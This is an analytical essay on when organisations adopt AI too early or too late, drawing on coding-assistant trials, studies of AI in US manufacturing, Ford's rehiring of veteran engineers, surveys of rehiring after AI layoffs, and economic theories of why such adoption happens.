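A developer who writes code faster with an AI assistant may never see the time a colleague loses in checking it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the amount of software the companies produced. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes a similar pattern in data from 22,000 developers, where review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than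 individual output. Those growth rates don't show whether the added problems outweighed the gains, since bugs and incidents may have started from a low level.

A company can avoid these problems by choosing the tasks in advance and randomly assigning each one to be done with or without the tool, as METR did, and by recording the time reviewers spend, which METR's first trial left out. But it would need many tasks. METR had 246, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero. With a quarter as many, the interval would have been about twice as wide, and the same 19% slowdown could easily have been due to chance.

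### How quickly the result went out of date

Developers in METR's first trial were, as a group, 19% slower with AI. Less than a year later, the ten who also took part in the second trial were an estimated 18% faster. The later figure is uncertain, and the tasks and pay had changed, but METR's interviews also suggest an improvement. Most of it probably came from better tools, since the first trial showed no clear sign that developers got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. This differs from the usual J-curve, where performance recovers because the organisation learns to use the tools it bought.

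A company that tested the tools in March 2025 and rejected them could have been right at the time but losing money on that decision by the following winter. A company that adopted them early might have worked more slowly for several months and then been better placed to use the agents that followed, though METR's data can't show whether early practice helped. Both companies needed to repeat their tests. Asking the developers again wouldn't have been enough, because an answer of "about 20% faster" would have been wrong by 39 percentage points in the first trial and roughly right in the second.

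## Factory AI: early losses in US manufacturing and Ford's quality systems

METR's developers probably got faster because their tools improved. A factory can also get more out of AI by reorganising its work around it, but this takes time, and output may fall in the meantime. The prospect of later gains is the strongest argument for adopting a system that performs worse at first.

The best evidence comes from a study of tens of thousands of American manufacturers. Firms that adopted AI lost productivity at first, and those that survived later grew faster. Ford's case is less well measured, but its executives said in 2026 that they had relied too much on automated quality systems and too little on experienced engineers.

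### Why output falls first

A factory that installs AI has to train its staff, collect data in a form the software can use, and change routines that suited the old equipment. This takes time and money away from production. The software may also have to learn. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that adjusts the settings on a production line. It has to try unfamiliar settings to find better ones, and some will be worse. A factory that doesn't yet trust the new line may also pay to keep a backup line running.

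Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI costs a plant $1 million a year for two years and then earns it an extra $500,000 a year. A manager who judged the system after two years would see only a $2 million loss. Ignoring interest, the plant recovers that money by the end of year six and is $2 million ahead by the end of year ten.

But the plant can't be sure the gains will come. If it can return to the old process after two bad years, failure costs $2 million, so adoption is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50%. If it can't go back and loses $1 million a year for the whole decade, the chance has to be above 83%. When the chance is between those two figures, adoption is worthwhile only if the plant has kept its fallback capacity (the staff, skills and procedures it would need to go back).

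### The losses in American factories

McElheran and colleagues, working with the US Census Bureau, used two surveys of manufacturers. One covered about 55,000 firms in 2017. In the other, managers of about 28,500 plants reported how much AI they used in 2021 for jobs such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. Only about 23% of plants used any AI by 2021, and most of those used it for a small part of their production.

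The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index was 1.33% less productive, meaning it produced less from the same labour, equipment and other inputs. This result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.

In the raw data, the plants that used more AI produced more. But they were also bigger, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for size, industry and a few other differences. It became a loss when they also adjusted for how much machinery and other capital each plant had. A manager who saw successful companies using AI could easily have concluded, wrongly, that AI was the reason for their success.

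The researchers also compared the same firms in 2012, when they assume almost nobody used AI, and in 2017. Firms that adopted more AI became about 2% less productive. Both estimates may be too small. Managers' answers measure AI use imprecisely, which pulls the estimates towards zero. In the 2021 comparison, good management could also hide part of the damage if well-run plants were more likely to adopt AI.

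The losses don't seem to be only an accounting effect, in which a company records the cost of training but not the value of the skills. Using another method, the researchers found that adopting AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people, at least in the short run. Plants usually hold extra half-finished goods because they expect interruptions.

### Where the 44% figure comes from

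That other method also produced the study's most striking number, a productivity loss of about 44%. The researchers couldn't assign AI to factories at random, so they looked for an instrument, something that makes some plants more likely to adopt AI but doesn't otherwise affect their productivity.

The estimate relies on a survey question about what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. About 12% of managers named a lack of AI expertise. Plants whose managers didn't name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 of a standard deviation, and produced about 6% less than otherwise similar plants. If expertise affects output only through AI, that small amount of extra AI caused the whole 6% loss. Compounding the loss about 12 times, to represent a full standard deviation of AI use, gives a 54% fall in labour productivity, or 44% when the comparison also allows for capital.

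The scaling makes the estimate fragile because it magnifies any other difference between the two groups by the same factor. For example, a manager who had never thought seriously about AI might not have complained about a lack of experts. If plants with such managers were also less productive for unrelated reasons, the estimate would wrongly include that difference in the effect of AI.

McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in single-plant firms, where the instrument didn't predict AI use. It didn't predict productivity there either, which is reassuring, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one in the full sample. The 44% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 65%. An earlier version of the study put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity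 paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

Even if the method is sound, the 44% figure describes only marginal adopters, meaning plants that used AI heavily only because expertise wasn't an obstacle. These plants make up about 3% of the sample and were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised, so they probably had less of the data that AI needs. The figure leaves out plants that would have adopted AI anyway because they expected large benefits. A loss of one or two per cent is a better guess for a typical adopter, while the 44% is a warning to companies considering AI mainly because they are able to adopt it.

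### Young firms and old firms

Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster than other firms over those four years. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. These gains are small, and the average firm seems to have recovered only a fraction of the 2% of productivity it had lost, although the two productivity measures differ slightly.

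The effects also differ greatly by firm age, which the averages don't show. The table uses the study's estimates to show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use on firms of three ages.

| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.1% |
| 25 years | −2% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4% | about 0% |

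These figures are rough because they are based on the assumption that the effect of AI changes smoothly with the logarithm of a firm's age. But they suggest that the J-curve doesn't describe the youngest or oldest firms very well. Young firms gained from the start, while the oldest firms lost productivity and had seen little benefit four years later. Firms that pursued growth through new products and markets also had smaller early losses.

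The growth figures leave out firms that closed. If AI contributed to some of those closures, the figures overstate the later gains. But plants without AI seem to have benefited when other plants in the same company adopted it, so a large company might reasonably accept a loss at one factory to learn something useful for the rest.

Older plants lost more partly because they dropped management practices that had worked. Their ordinary workers became less likely to review performance figures or know production targets. The study cites earlier research on an American car plant to explain why such habits matter. Line workers there wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers collected the notes and changed the process, so what one worker noticed helped everyone who did the same job.

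McElheran and colleagues estimated how much productivity plants lost by dropping these practices. They combined the size of the decline with other research on how the practices affect productivity, including an experiment in Indian factories. They arrived at a loss of about 30%, roughly half of the 68% loss that the instrument method gives for plants at least 25 years old. The share is smaller if the losses are compounded, because a plant that has lost 32% of its productivity must lose another 53% of the remainder to be down 68%. The dropped practices then explain about a third of the loss, which is also the share given in the April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*.

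Either way, a plant could avoid some of this loss. Training and trial runs are hard to skip, but a plant can install cameras to check for defects and still ask its workers what is going wrong.

### When the gains arrive

The researchers couldn't determine when returns turn positive, because the surveys didn't record the year each plant adopted AI and the performance data end in 2022. They also consider their estimates of the later gains less reliable than those of the early losses, and probably too optimistic. A manager whose system is still losing money after three years therefore can't use the J-curve to tell whether it will eventually recover.

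The data also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Generative AI might cause a smaller dip, because an employee can start using a chatbot without rebuilding a production line. But a company that wants to automate whole processes with generative AI would still have to reorganise the work.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score how deeply large American companies had adopted AI between 2016 and 2025, based on the companies' annual reports. Profit margins followed a J-curve from no adoption to deep adoption, but revenue per employee showed no significant relationship with AI. Yu and colleagues make no claim about causes. Two thirds of the heaviest adopters in 2025 were technology companies, many of which sell AI, so their profits are weak evidence of how buying AI affects a company.

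### What Ford's automated systems did

On 24 June 2026, Ford executives told reporters how the company had dealt with years of expensive quality problems. In Bloomberg's account, reprinted in Transport Topics as *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements.

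Neither quotation identifies the systems that fell short. The best-described Ford system uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). When it finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who can fix the part before it moves on. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants and seems happy with them.

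A camera can detect a badly attached hose, but a correctly attached hose can still fail because the design is wrong. Poon's remark about design requirements suggests that Ford's software had missed design faults of this kind.

Ford thinks AI is better than people at some checks. In *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering* (Ghacham, 2026), Poon describes software that compares hundreds of complicated readings from vehicle tests and picks out any that look slightly unusual, a task people find very hard.

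It isn't clear that any particular system performed worse than the process it replaced. Ford hasn't published figures for how many defects its engineers and its software each caught. Ford's admissions are some evidence, since companies rarely volunteer that they misjudged a technology. But Ford made them the day before a survey ranked it first among mainstream brands, when admitting a past mistake made its recovery sound more impressive.

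### Who the 350 engineers were

The more detailed reports don't support the headline of Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, which adds that Ford was bringing them back.

Bloomberg reported that Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. Ford's own descriptions vary. It told Rogelberg that it had hired more than 350 specialists, but Ford (2026) puts the number of veteran engineers hired at roughly 300. In a statement printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said that it added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". The group therefore included people Ford rehired, recruited from elsewhere or promoted, but there is no published breakdown.

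There is also no good evidence that AI had taken the specialists' jobs. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage of expertise to a 2019 restructuring, which Ford presented as a way to reduce bureaucracy and management layers. In 2023, Ford lost over $1 billion as hundreds of defects forced it to slow production and hold back finished vehicles for manual inspection. It began adding the specialists at about that time.

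More likely, Ford lost experienced people for other reasons and then expected too much of its software. Poon said that some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. If so, Ford lost both the engineers' own checks and the advice that would have improved the software.

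### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what skilled people know from experience but haven't put into words, and often can't. A design document might say that a seal must survive a certain temperature, but an engineer who has seen a similar seal fail may know that the trouble starts when the car stands outside for a week in winter and then makes a short trip. If nobody wrote that down, software that reads the design documents can't learn it.

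A company could record some of this knowledge if it made the effort. According to an editor's note in The Autopian's *Why Ford Needed 'Graybeards' To Fix Problems AI Couldn't Even See*, Chrysler wrote down far too few of its best practices before many of its veterans left, and it encouraged people to change departments every two years, so few stayed long enough to become experts in anything. Other knowledge is harder to record because an engineer may not remember it until a particular drawing brings it to mind.

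Ford's remedy suits the second kind. The veterans have no daily production duties. They run compulsory weekly reviews to look for ways a design could fail, train younger staff, and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools. In one case described by Carscoops, specialist Samuel Matt and his team found early in testing that part of the manual tailgate closure on a new version of the Explorer didn't work.

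Like human checking, tacit knowledge is easy to undervalue when a company is cutting costs. At a carmaker, the effects of losing it may take years to appear because cars take years to design and sell. Ford could regain some of the knowledge through hiring because suppliers and other carmakers still employed people who had it. Companies could not do this if their whole industry stopped training such engineers.

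### How much credit the engineers deserve

Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's (2026) Initial Quality Study, which counts the problems owners have in their first 90 days with a new car and also uses repair data from dealers. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before, when it ranked tenth.

Part of the improvement was industry-wide. The industry average fell from 192 to 175, so if Ford had only kept pace, it would have scored about 176, again close to average. The remaining 24 points need an explanation specific to Ford, and the company offers several. It put engineering, manufacturing and purchasing under one manager in 2023, replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, involved suppliers earlier and tested its software much more heavily. Poon also mentions longer engine tests and daily teardowns of finished engines.

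Ford's largest gain was in infotainment, the screens and phone connections in the dashboard. The company attributes this gain to better software, so engineers who review hardware designs probably contributed little to it. The survey counts annoyances as well as faults, and cupholders were the biggest single source of improvement across the industry in 2026.

The veteran engineers may well have helped, and the benefits could grow as more of the cars they reviewed reach customers. But a 90-day survey is a poor test of people whose job is to prevent failures that might appear after five or ten years. Recalls are a better test, and Ford still had the worst recall record in America in June 2026. Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator, which is reasonable, because many of them concern vehicles that Ford designed before most of the engineers arrived. The Autopian expects that we won't know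 whether they fixed the problem for another couple of years. Even then, outsiders won't be able to tell how much the engineers contributed unless Ford publishes which faults their reviews caught and which ones the software had missed.

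## How often organisations replace people too early, and how often they wait too long

News coverage is a poor guide to how often replacement goes wrong. Ford's executives chose to tell reporters about their mistake, but most companies keep quiet about failed replacements. They also have little reason to announce successful ones, such as software that now handles their invoices well. Nobody knows how many attempts there have been, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the known failures. Five failures would be half of ten attempts but only 1% of five hundred.

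Much of the coverage also relies on the same few companies. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) uses Klarna and Ford as examples of rehiring, and *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (Information Age, 2026) uses Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and IBM. A reader of ten such articles may learn about only four or five companies. Robodebt and MiDAS are well documented because courts and official investigators examined them, but most software is never examined that way.

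### What the surveys counted

Surveys could solve this problem by asking employers who never made the news. The most quoted figures come from five companies that sell to employers who are rethinking their staffing. Robert Half recruits workers, and SHL sells tests of what workers can do. Careerminds, which published *AI-led layoffs* (2026), helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Orgvue, which published *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), and Visier, which published *Layoff Boomerangs*, make software for planning and analysing a workforce.

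| Company | Who or what it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI, July 2026 | 32% later had to restore the same or similar roles |
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year, February 2026 | 36% rehired for more than half of the roles they had cut |
| Orgvue | Senior leaders who had made people redundant because of AI, early 2025 | 55% admitted wrong decisions about those redundancies |
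| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK, June and July 2026 | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |
| Visier | Employment records of 2.4 million people at 142 companies | 5.3% of laid-off staff returned to the same company |

SHL's figure is the least believable. It was 19% of all the Americans surveyed, though the headline of Hong's article presents it as the share of replaced workers whose employers want them back. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% would be roughly 30 million people. Yet Hong reports that employers blamed AI for only 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Those counts leave out unannounced cuts, but including them surely wouldn't make the total more than 100 times larger. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026)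 points out that SHL relied on workers' own accounts of why they lost their jobs, and that it counted invitations to return, whether or not anyone accepted.

One heading in Careerminds' report claims that 75% of organisations found AI redundancies cost more than they saved, but the figures underneath show that 31% lost money, 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead. The report also treats the small share of companies that waited more than a year to rehire, 2%, as a sign of speed, but it surveyed people who had made layoffs in the past 12 months, so hardly any of them could have waited that long. Its most useful result is that about 21% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, 66% said it had replaced some of them, and 12% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved.

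The 55% in Orgvue's survey has changed meaning as others repeated it. A leader who admits "wrong decisions" about redundancies may have trusted AI too much, or may have cut the wrong people. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* instead says that leaders called the cuts themselves the wrong decision. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* credits the research firm Forrester with a finding that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI. That may be Orgvue's number again, although ITPro treats the two companies' research as separate.

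Regret is also common after cuts unrelated to AI. Fortune (2023) reported that in an earlier Orgvue survey, 93% of leaders admitted making snap decisions to cut costs, and 38% already regretted them. The survey questions differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but some of the 55% would probably have regretted their layoffs even if AI had not been involved.

None of these surveys is presented as representative of all employers. The CIPD, the British professional body for HR staff, does present its survey that way. It surveyed 2,019 employers in autumn 2025 and weighted the answers by size, sector and industry. One in six said AI would shrink their headcount. In Orgvue's survey, 39% of leaders had already made people redundant because of AI. Orgvue asked only medium-sized and large organisations, which may explain part of the gap.

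### Employers, jobs and people

Robert Half's 32% and Visier's 5.3% can both be right because Robert Half counted employers that restored at least one role, while Visier counted individual people who came back. If each lost job independently had a 5.3% chance of being restored, an employer that cut seven jobs would have a 32% chance of restoring at least one, and an employer that cut twenty would have a 66% chance. Reversals can therefore be common among employers even if nearly all the lost jobs are never restored.

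Visier's figure is the only one of the five based on records rather than memory or opinion. It understates reversed decisions because it leaves out jobs that a company refilled with somebody else. It also covers layoffs of every kind. The data include only people who returned within 15 months and run from 2018 to 2024 (Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*), so most of these layoffs happened before companies had much AI to replace anyone with. The rate has been fairly stable since 2018 but rose recently, and Visier's researcher Andrea Derler told Axios that it was hard to tell why (Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*).

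Robert Half's figure has a different weakness. Of the American managers who restored roles, 40% said the work needed knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, but 39% cited business growth. An employer whose sales have risen might need more people even if the AI works as planned.

Robert Half also describes its result inconsistently. *The AI hiring paradox* reports that 3 in 10 of all employers cut jobs after adopting AI and later restored them. If that were right, and those employers were also about a third of the ones that had cut jobs, roughly 90% of employers would have cut jobs because of AI. That seems unlikely, because the same article reports that 54% of hiring managers expect AI to increase the number of jobs at their organisation. The 3 in 10 is almost certainly a share of the employers that made cuts.

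### Forecasts quoted as findings

Articles about rehiring often say that half of AI layoffs will be reversed. The claim began as a prediction in Forrester's *Predictions 2026* that half of the layoffs companies attribute to AI would be "quietly reversed", with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* restates the prediction as "over half".

Gartner, another research firm, has made three forecasts that are easy to confuse:

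- In December 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations expecting major AI-driven cuts would abandon those plans by 2027.
- In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027, under different job titles.
- In October 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI by 2029.

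Gartner's February forecast counts companies and its October forecast counts people, so the drop from 50% to 30% doesn't mean Gartner became more optimistic about AI. Neither firm explains in its announcements how it arrived at its percentages, and the deadlines haven't passed, so for now the forecasts are opinions from companies that sell advice on the subject.

### Cutting jobs before the AI is ready

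In Gartner's autumn 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, even though customer service is one of the jobs people most expect AI to take over. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. But over 80% of organisations expected to reduce their number of agents, and 91% of leaders were under pressure from executives to introduce AI, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025), which draws on the same survey.

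Some companies act on such expectations before they have anything to replace the staff with. Forrester's J. P. Gownder, quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2026), said that when his firm asks companies whether they have a mature, vetted AI application ready to do the work, nine times out of ten they don't and haven't started on one. That figure seems to be his summary of conversations rather than a measured rate. Gartner similarly complained in its October announcement that many organisations decide how many people to let go before they understand what the work requires. In its July 2026 survey of 297 heads of HR, only 19% of organisations had workforce planning that dealt effectively with these questions.

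A company in this position has no system that could underperform, but its cuts are still the clearest kind of premature automation. Planning ahead is sometimes sensible, though, because AI has been improving quickly. A company that stops filling vacancies a year early, as Klarna did, may avoid layoffs later. It takes less risk than a company that dismisses people, because it loses staff gradually and can start hiring again if the software performs poorly.

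Other companies blame AI for cuts they made to save money. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, reported by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off American workers named AI as the main reason. Workers may not know the real reason, but both results cast some doubt on the idea that AI is already displacing people on a large scale. Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, and some of that increase may come from employers learning that AI is an acceptable explanation.

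These excuses distort the rehiring figures too. Suppose a company dismisses 50 people because sales are poor, blames AI, and hires 20 back when sales recover. A survey would count this as a failed AI replacement, although no AI did the work.

Reversals are an unreliable measure of premature replacement because they include companies that simply grew and leave out bad systems that nobody reverses. American clinics, for example, dismissed no one when they adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms, and they never reversed the adoption in a way that would show up in surveys like these. The evidence doesn't support an overall rate. At most, it suggests that perhaps a third of the employers that cut jobs because of AI later restore at least some of them, for reasons that include growth. Nobody seems to have measured the rate properly, which would require picking a random sample of replacements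 at the time of the decision and comparing each one's results with those of the old process.

### Waiting too long

Some employers have apparently made both mistakes. In a Robert Half survey of Canadian hiring managers, 37% of those who had restored roles cut because of AI said that their teams hadn't fully or consistently adopted the AI tools.

Delay is even harder to count than premature replacement, because it produces no layoff announcements or rehiring. Suppose an office handles 100,000 cases a year, and a program would save it $1 a case after covering the cost of every error. Waiting three years to adopt the program would cost the office $300,000, but its accounts would not show the loss.

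The best evidence of this mistake concerns individuals. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to use an algorithm's advice less than its accuracy warrants. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts in which professionals made worse decisions because they under-used such advice. The usual explanation is overconfidence. These findings don't contradict the mammogram studies, in which radiologists may have trusted CAD too much, since people can misjudge a tool in either direction.

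Almog's own experiment tested another explanation, that people worry about how using AI makes them look. He hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator would decide who got a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

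Workers whose use of AI was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. Their worry about being penalised for using AI was justified, at least when other workers judged them. In a later round, returning workers rated one another and penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The task was short and simple, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital or a court, where people have careers and reputations to protect.

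An organisation can buy a good system and still get little from it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who work in, or closely with, medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One legal expert said that it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Another objected that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer about whether someone is likely to reoffend, but can't cross-examine a risk score. That objection is sound, and a more accurate score wouldn't answer it.

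Overall use of AI is still growing gradually. Only 27% of the technology leaders Robert Half surveyed said that AI was deeply integrated into their organisation's business processes. The other 73% aren't necessarily too slow, because some may have tried the available tools and found them inadequate. Later studies suggest that the American radiologists who ignored computer-aided detection for mammograms in its first years lost nothing by waiting, though they could easily have seemed too cautious at the time.

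## What the cases share and which explanations survive

These tables compare the nine cases, starting with the decision to use each system and who paid for its failures.

| Case | What was worse | Who chose it | Who bore the loss | What the chooser measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram marking (CAD) | More false alarms at first, no clear gain in cancers found | Clinics | Patients and insurers | Little, since no single clinic read enough mammograms to test it |
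| Epic's first sepsis model | Accuracy far below the advertised level, effect on care unclear | Hospitals | Patients and staff | Often only the seller's accuracy figure |
| Robodebt | Accuracy of debts | Ministers and officials | Claimants, later taxpayers | Savings, and the share of letters that ended in a debt |
| MiDAS | Accuracy of fraud findings | A state agency | Claimants | No error rate published until late 2016 |
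| Klarna's bot | Probably answers to complex questions | Senior managers | Customers, and Klarna if they left | Satisfaction, speed, repeat inquiries, cost |
| Commonwealth Bank's bot | The staffing forecast | Managers | Staff | Calls the bot took over |
| Coding assistants, early 2025 | Speed | The developers | Whoever paid for their time | Their own sense of time |
| AI in US factories | Productivity | Managers | The firms | Unknown |
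| Ford's quality systems | Probably detection of design faults | Executives | Ford and its customers | Not published |

| Case | How the problem came to light | How long it took | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram marking (CAD) | Academic studies | 9 years from approval | It stayed |
| Epic's first sepsis model | A university study | 3 years from release | Epic revised it, but many hospitals kept the original |
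| Robodebt | Complaints, newspapers, court cases | 4 months from full launch to the newspapers, over 3 years to the end of averaging | It ended |
| MiDAS | Lawsuits, auditors, a state review | 3 years | The state agreed to reform it |
| Klarna's bot | The chief executive's own account | 15 months | It stayed, and Klarna began recruiting its own human agents |
| Commonwealth Bank's bot | A union dispute | 1 month | The bank reversed the job cuts |
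| Coding assistants, early 2025 | A randomised trial | Months | They stayed, and newer ones are probably faster |
| AI in US factories | Research using census surveys | Up to 8 years | Unknown |
| Ford's quality systems | Defects and repair costs | Several years | They stayed, and Ford added veteran engineers |

The evidence is much stronger for Robodebt and MiDAS, which made huge numbers of wrong decisions, than for Klarna and Ford, neither of which has published an error rate.

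Only the Australian department is known to have compared the new method with the old one on the same cases before launch, and it went ahead despite the poor result. Most of the other organisations relied on a figure that was easy to get, and usually somebody outside management found the problem.

### Lower cost

If organisations adopt worse systems to save money, their costs should fall, and they should keep the systems for as long as the savings exceed the damage to the organisation. Klarna fits this well, since it reported roughly the savings it had forecast and kept the bot. Robodebt's planners also expected to save money, but the department had to hire many temporary staff. Computer-aided detection and sepsis alerts gave clinicians extra work and replaced nobody.

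*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) turns the cost explanation into a formal model. An organisation gives a task to AI if the AI's "risk-adjusted" cost is lower than a person's. That cost includes running the system, a share of the cost of developing it, and an allowance for unreliability, broken rules and damage to the organisation's reputation. In the basic version, the cheaper option gets the whole task, even if the difference is one cent. A small error in estimating the risk can therefore give the whole task to the more expensive option. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real firms.

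Automation displaces workers from a task, but it can also make production cheaper, so firms produce more and hire people for other tasks. If the saving is small, workers are still displaced, but firms create little new demand for labour. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this kind of automation so-so technology. Acemoglu's examples are self-checkout machines and automated phone menus, according to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*.

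Suppose a task costs $10 in labour. Software that does it for $9.90 displaces the same worker as software that does it for $2, but saves only 10 cents instead of $8.

Taxes can lead a firm to choose software over workers even when the software costs more before tax. According to Brown, American labour has faced an average tax rate of about 25% in recent decades, while the rate on capital, such as equipment and software, fell to about 5% in the 2000s and 2010s. If both taxes are treated as a simple mark-up, a job that needs either $10 of labour or $11 of software would cost the firm $12.50 with labour and $11.55 with software. The firm buys the software, even though it uses a dollar more in resources.

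*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that even modest tax reforms could raise American employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, disputes the paper's comparison of tax rates and its remedy, and argues that taxing machinery more heavily would slow wage growth.

High wages can have the same effect. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine. But if wages elsewhere reflect what people produce there, the economy has spent $25 to free up labour worth $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that firms' tendency to automate such workers' jobs offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation over the period they studied (MIT Economics, *Study*).

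These arguments may explain a lot of automation, but little of what happened in the nine cases. None of the cases offers evidence that tax made the difference, and Klarna's outsourced agents are unlikely to have earned much more than they could elsewhere. So-so technology also doesn't have to make more errors than people do. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu has used Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant as an example of so-so technology. But that project caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later called it a mistake, so it looks more like a bad forecast than a small saving.

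### Investment in later gains

A manager might knowingly accept a loss now in return for a larger gain later. In that case, performance should follow the J-curve, and the manager should have expected the dip.

The idea that organisations knowingly accept an early loss in return for later gains only partly fits the American factories. The average firm recovered just a fraction of its early loss, and we don't know whether managers expected that loss. The idea doesn't fit the developers with coding assistants, who hadn't knowingly accepted a slowdown.

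In a survey by IBM (2025), chief executives said that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the last few years. This could mean that most of the projects were bad or that it was too early to judge them, and low returns alone don't show which.

### Copying for legitimacy

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike because they want to look legitimate, even if this doesn't make them more efficient. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as a government that funds it. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that doesn't know what works will copy others. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share the same training and carry the same ideas from employer to employer.

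The New York public television station WNET faced all three, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. It relied on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it tried not to upset its critics in Washington. It also worked with consultants, and DiMaggio and Powell thought consulting firms added to the pressure to conform.

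DiMaggio and Powell's account overlaps with Abrahamson's work on forced selection, fads and fashions, but its emphasis on legitimacy helps explain why a disappointing practice might survive. If an organisation adopted a system to look modern or responsible, evidence that it works badly doesn't remove the reason for having it. Computer-aided detection partly fits this explanation, since a radiologist who used it could cite that in their defence if a patient sued.

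There is better evidence, from the Resume.org survey of hiring managers, that firms want to look as if they are using AI. But a company can give that impression without adopting an AI system.

### Informational cascades

Organisations can also copy one another sensibly, because others may know something they don't. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how such copying can lead a whole industry to the wrong choice even if everyone in it reasons correctly.

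Suppose companies decide one after another whether to adopt a new system. The system is equally likely to be better or worse than the existing process. Each company runs a private test that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each company can also see what earlier companies decided, but not their test results.

1. Company A has only its own test, so it follows the result.
2. Company B can work out A's result from A's decision. If B's own test agrees, B does the same as A. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin.
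3. Suppose A and B both adopted. Company C knows that A's test was favourable and that B's probably was too. Even if C's own test is unfavourable, the chance that the system is better is still about 53%, so C adopts.
4. Company D knows that C would have adopted whatever its test showed. C's decision therefore tells D nothing new, and D is in the same position as C was. So is everyone after D.

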